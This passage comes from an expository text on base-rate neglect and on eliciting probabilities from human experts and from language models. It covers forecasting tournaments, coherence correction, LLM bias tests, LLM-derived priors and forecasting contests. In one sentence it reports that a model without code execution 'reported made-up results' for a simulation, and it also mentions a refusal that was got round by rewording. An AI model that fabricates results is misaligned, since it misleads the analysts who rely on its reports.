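The expert can also start from the wrong class. Kuhnert and colleagues describe a fish biologist who helped estimate the number of longtail tuna from net catches. The model required the probability that a net would catch a fish of a given size, so the biologist estimated the sizes of fish in the whole population and in the catch. His figures implied 137.9 fish per square kilometre, which the researchers considered very unrealistic. When they showed him a graph of his estimates, it emerged that he had relied on Taiwanese catch records,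 the data he knew best. His revised figures implied 1.81 fish per square kilometre.

Kuhnert and colleagues attribute the mistake to hindsight bias and overconfidence, but the biologist also made a reference-class error by taking his figures from the wrong population. The graph helped him see the consequences of his estimates, but the researchers went back to him because the first result was absurd. They might have accepted a result that was five times too high instead of 76 times.

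#### What forecasters learned in an hour

Forecasting tournaments provide the best test of teaching people to start from comparison classes. In a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community, the Good Judgment Project gave some of its volunteers less than an hour of training a year and compared them with an untrained group. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% in each of four years.

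They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. To see how large a 10% improvement is, imagine a forecaster who always gives her preferred answer a 70% chance and is right 70% of the time. Her score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she instead gave 75% and was right 75% of the time, her score would be 0.1875, about 11% lower. That is a useful gain for an hour's work, but it wouldn't correct a prior that is 50 times too high.

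Comparison classes came first in the training checklist, but forecasters also learned to average several estimates, use polls and statistical models, extrapolate trends, and watch for overconfidence and for seeking evidence that confirms what they already believe. Any of these lessons could have produced the gain, and Chang and colleagues call for research into which parts of the training worked. To isolate the effect of base rates, an experiment would have to teach one group only about comparison classes and another group everything else.

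In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes a second type of training, in which forecasters learned to think through best and worst cases and to make their probabilities add up to 100%. If probability training improved forecasts more than this course did, that would be better evidence for statistical methods in general, but it still wouldn't show whether using base rates in particular helped.

Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting tournaments*, credit the project's victory to four things: training, teams and prediction markets that rewarded careful thinking, special teams for the best forecasters, and better formulas for combining forecasts. The winning margin therefore doesn't measure the effect of training alone.

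Some questions have no obvious comparison class. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) give the example of a cyberattack that leaves the United States completely defenceless. They suggest that people can still express a degree of belief based on the available evidence and revise it by Bayes' rule. This gives the expert a way to handle new evidence, but not a way to choose an accurate starting probability.

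### Answers that can't all be right

If an expert puts the chance of a fault at 30% and the chance of no fault at 80%, at least one answer is wrong. *Coherence correction* replaces these numbers with the closest set that obeys the rules of probability. If "closest" means the smallest sum of squared changes, the correction subtracts five percentage points from each, leaving 25% and 75%. The analyst can do this without further work from the expert and without knowing the true answer.

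*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* reports a test of this on working analysts. Some had learned a structured technique for comparing hypotheses, of the kind US agencies have had to use since a 2004 reform law, but they were no more accurate than colleagues without the training. When the researchers adjusted the analysts' probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61%. That figure includes the effect of averaging, which often improves estimates by itself.

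Making probabilities add up to 100% won't necessarily correct base-rate neglect. Someone who gives Steve an 80% chance of being a librarian and a 20% chance of being a farmer has ignored the base rate, but her answers add up perfectly. To detect the error, the analyst has to ask for numbers that connect the case to the population. One useful rule is

P(fault | alarm) ≤ P(fault) / P(alarm)

because units that are faulty *and* set off the alarm can't outnumber all faulty units. Suppose an engineer says that 2% of units are faulty, that the alarm sounds for 12% of units, and that 90% of units that set it off are faulty. By her own first two numbers, the last can't be more than 17%.

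The rule shows that her answers conflict, but not which one is wrong. A program that minimizes the sum of squared changes would leave the 90% almost untouched. It would raise the share of faulty units from 2% to about 7% and lower the share that set off the alarm from 12% to about 8%, because small probabilities need only small changes in percentage points. This would make the numbers consistent by replacing a correct base rate with a wrong one. If the 2% and the 12% come from the factory's records, the analyst should hold both fixed and let the program change only the engineer's 90%.

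## Language models as a source of the probabilities

Analysts who lack experts can now ask a language model for the probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, gives two reasons for doing so: few people understand both AI development and the field at risk, and formal elicitation is expensive. A language model can also fill in a table of a thousand conditional probabilities, which no expert has time to do.

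But these programs learn from human writing and might learn human errors too. A model could neglect a base rate that the question states, as people do in the cab problem. It could also supply a wrong base rate of its own, as the family physicians in Istanbul did. Tests from 2025 and 2026 are much more reassuring about the first error than the second.

### Questions the model may have read

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on 16 classic questions, 100 times each. One was a base-rate question from Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 paper. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B gave the rational answer every time. Claude 3 Opus never did; 10% of its answers matched the usual human error, and the rest were wrong in some other way. All four models got the conjunction question (the Linda type) right every time. On questions about beliefs, the newer large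 models were about 41 percentage points more likely to answer rationally than their predecessors.

These models date from 2022 to 2024, so the trend is more informative than the scores. The scores may also overstate the models' ability, because textbooks and blogs have printed the famous problems for decades, usually with the solution. A model trained on those pages can reproduce "41%" for the cab problem without being able to use any other base rate. Asking the same question 100 times doesn't help, because it still tests only one problem.

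Researchers can avoid this by writing new stories with new numbers, inventing a subject that no text describes, hiding the names of the variables, or using data from after the model's training.

The benchmark *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) takes a different precaution by asking every question twice, with and without the detail that is supposed to cause the bias, and measuring how far the answer moves. On judgement questions, the answers from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B moved by 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale. Prompts meant to remove the bias lowered accuracy by 4.4%. However, these figures pool base rates with anchoring, sunk costs and a preference for the status quo, so we can't tell how much the base-rate questions contributed.

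### New problems with stated numbers

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested six set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 24 new scenarios with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%. It measured how strongly the answers responded to the base rate, using the weight *a* from the experiments on people, where 1 is correct and people average about 0.6. When the models gave one direct answer, the weights were close to 1 and the errors were small, which left little room for counts to improve the answers.

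Those questions set the numbers out clearly, but Jhang also tested models on questions that hid the numbers in prose. Among models that answered without a reasoning phase, the average error of a single answer ranged from 11 points for Gemma 4 26B to 26 points for Qwen3 8B, across several answer scales. On the ordinary 0-to-100 scale, 14 of 32 answers from Qwen3 nearly matched a percentage in the story, much as people repeat the witness's 80%. The error of gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before it answers, was below a tenth of a point.

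Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same contrast with problems that no model could have memorised. They generated protein classes with invented names and random properties. Each model received the prior and all the distributions, saw the results of up to six experiments, and gave a probability for each of eight classes. Without reasoning, all five models gave probabilities far from the exact Bayesian answer after a few experiments. The three that could reason came close to it when they did, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

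A harder version of the problem had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the right method, but it could not run one and reported made-up results. Once it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the right answer. As in Edwards's division of labour, ordinary code did the arithmetic.

Models do worse when nobody states the likelihoods. In the courtroom game of *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), even large models' answers correlated only moderately with the Bayesian ones. Telling the models to follow Bayes' rule didn't remove their deviations from it.

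### Several estimates instead of one

People sometimes make more accurate estimates by averaging several of their own. Jhang tested whether this also works for language models. In the last round, four models that answered without a reasoning phase solved new base-rate problems in four ways.

| What the prompt requested | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One direct answer | 5.05 |
| Worked arithmetic, then an answer | 0.76 |
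| Several estimates | 7.75 |
| Several estimates, each with a weight | 10.51 |

Asking for more estimates made the answers worse, and asking for weights made them worse still. Using those weights in the average did almost no harm, since the simple and weighted averages of the same estimates differed in error by only 0.05 points.

On the six earlier set-ups, using several estimates raised the error of Claude Sonnet 5.5 by about one point and slightly lowered that of GPT-6.1 Sol. On a different task, which presented the same facts as either success rates or failure rates, using several weighted estimates cut the average error from 7.9 points to 2.1, but most of that improvement came from one model. For base rates, asking a model to show its working helps an analyst more than asking it for more answers.

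### Doctors, nurses and a charge of hypocrisy

In the problems so far, the question supplied the base rate. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet supply it themselves. In their problem, a man and a woman work at the same hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. Each model estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, was told that one of the two had performed surgery, and estimated the chance again. It also estimated what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. Vitali and Banaji then applied Bayes' rule to each model's own numbers, and the model's final answers were close to the calculated probabilities.

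This is weaker evidence of skill with base rates than it seems. In at least 99% of trials, the models estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery, so whoever performed the surgery had to be the doctor, whatever the base rate.

The comparison also tests only whether a model's numbers agree with one another. Before the news about surgery, the median estimate that the man was the doctor was about 67% for Claude and 73% for GPT-4o. If 60% of doctors and 12% of nurses are men, roughly the American figures, the odds are

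(0.60 × 0.88) / (0.40 × 0.12) = 11

which is a probability of 92%. Both models therefore seem to have started from a base rate that was much too even.

In a second experiment, the models solved a similar problem about pilots and flight attendants. They then read about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, and rated a person who had said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's median ratings were 3 to 4 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models themselves had just used base rates for men and women.

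The charge doesn't hold for accuracy, at least. If no nurse performs surgery, as the models almost always answered, both people are certainly doctors and the person the models rated is wrong. The low fairness ratings are harder to explain this way. GPT-4o refused one of the questions about likelihoods until the researchers reworded it. An analyst who needs base rates that differ between men and women should check a model's figures against records.

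### Priors and network tables

Nafar and Venable (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, asked language models for the conditional probabilities in 80 published Bayesian networks, a task that human experts do. The networks came from fields ranging from healthcare to finance. The models' answers were better than random or uniform numbers, but this is a weak test because a uniform table contains no knowledge and the models may have seen some of the published networks in training.

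*Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses* (2025) used priors from ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to study survival with glioblastoma, a brain cancer. It reports that this saved weeks of work, that a radiation oncologist found the priors sensible, and that all three sets of priors led to nearly the same results. It adds that three human experts would be unlikely to agree so well.

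Such agreement is reassuring only if the models make independent errors, and *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) found that they don't. The paper studied regressions, which predict an outcome such as a house price from several features. Each feature has a coefficient that determines how far the prediction moves when the feature changes. The regressions were fitted to only 20 or 50 cases, so a good prior for the coefficients should help. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite supplied a best guess and a margin of uncertainty for each coefficient.

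The errors in these guesses had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, whether Zou and Liu repeated the question, rephrased it or switched to the other company's model. Averaging 20 guesses with errors of equal size removes 78% of the typical error if the errors are independent, but only about 2% if their correlation is 0.95. Zou and Liu found that an average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer. An analyst who treats those answers as the opinions of 20 independent experts will be far too confident.

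Much of the shared error arose because the models gave the effect of each feature by itself, not its effect with the other features held fixed. Large houses have more rooms, so a regression that includes the full separate effects of both size and rooms counts some of the evidence twice.

Zou and Liu compared the models' priors with standard ones that start every coefficient at zero. Gemini's priors lowered the prediction error by 5.8% on New York housing data, which it can't have memorized because the data came from after its training. The models' priors helped only marginally on two other datasets, and did worse on average than the standard ones on a fourth, of Californian house prices. Across 18 further problems, they helped in six and hurt in four. When Zou and Liu hid the feature names, Claude set every coefficient to zero, so whatever it contributed came from the names.

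The stated margins were unreliable: they contained the true coefficient anywhere from 10% to 100% of the time, depending on the problem. Zou and Liu also cite a test of eleven models in which ranges meant to be 95% certain contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time, compared with about 65% for people in some studies. They propose keeping the model's best guess and using the data to set how much weight it gets. With this method, a wrong guess did a quarter as much harm as with a common default margin. The method requires data, so it can't help someone who asked a model because they had none.

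Network builders face another difficulty: they often ask for one probability at a time, and a model's separate answers can be inconsistent. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for probabilities of related future events and checked whether the answers would let someone construct a bet the model was sure to lose. When each question had its own chat, in almost every test more than half of the sets of answers allowed such a bet. When the questions shared a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers allowed one in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B's in one case out of 30.

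When all the questions are in one chat, however, the model can adjust its later answers to fit earlier ones, as Edwards suspected of the students who saw the running odds. In Vitali and Banaji's study, Claude's final answer was 100% in all 210 trials that began with the likelihoods, but its median was 95% when the likelihoods came last.

### Stand-ins for experts in AI risk models

Some researchers now build quantitative models of the harm that AI systems could do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate how much each parameter of a risk scenario changes as language models become more capable. The estimates come from human experts, who follow the IDEA protocol, and from language models playing experts in a simulated Delphi study (a procedure in which a panel gives estimates, sees anonymous feedback and revises its estimates).

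*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares the two panels on a model of ransomware attacks. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. But the simulated estimates implied that the risk sometimes fell as the AI system became able to solve harder tasks, whereas the human estimates implied that it rose steadily. The paper also warns that the simulated panel may underestimate the total risk.

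If the 6% means percentage points, it matters little for a probability near 50% but a great deal for a rare event. Agreement with human experts also doesn't establish accuracy, because a language model that matched the Istanbul physicians perfectly would repeat their errors. Nobody has a long enough record of AI-assisted attacks to check whether either panel is right.

The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did. Zou and Liu measured shared errors, so this agreement probably reflects a common source more than greater certainty. Other comparisons have been less favourable. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate such panels, cites a 2024 study in which simulated ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's.

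### Forecasts compared with professionals'

Forecasting contests have right answers that no model can have read in advance. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares bots with professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, using questions from May to August 2026. A team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The spring 2026 contest was about as close, but a year earlier the professionals had led by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI models have probably caught up with superforecasters on a separate benchmark.

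A forecaster who badly neglected base rates would struggle to do this well. Suppose that 5% of the events in a set of questions happen. Someone who always says 5% gets a Brier score of 0.048, while someone who is swayed by vivid details and always says 30% gets 0.11, more than twice as bad. The best bots are therefore unlikely to make errors that large on most questions in these contests.

The score, though, depends on the base rate a bot starts from, how it reads the news and any averaging of several forecasts, so a good score can hide a weakness in any one of them. To isolate the effect of the base rate, an experimenter would have to vary it while holding the evidence fixed, as Jhang did with invented cases.

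The contests also test final probabilities, whereas a network builder needs priors and likelihoods. Many of those concern rare events, such as a disease that affects one woman in 10,000, and no contest will score them. Bots can search for a published rate before they forecast. A network builder can likewise ask the language model to find the figure and its source, then check both, instead of accepting a number from the model's memory.
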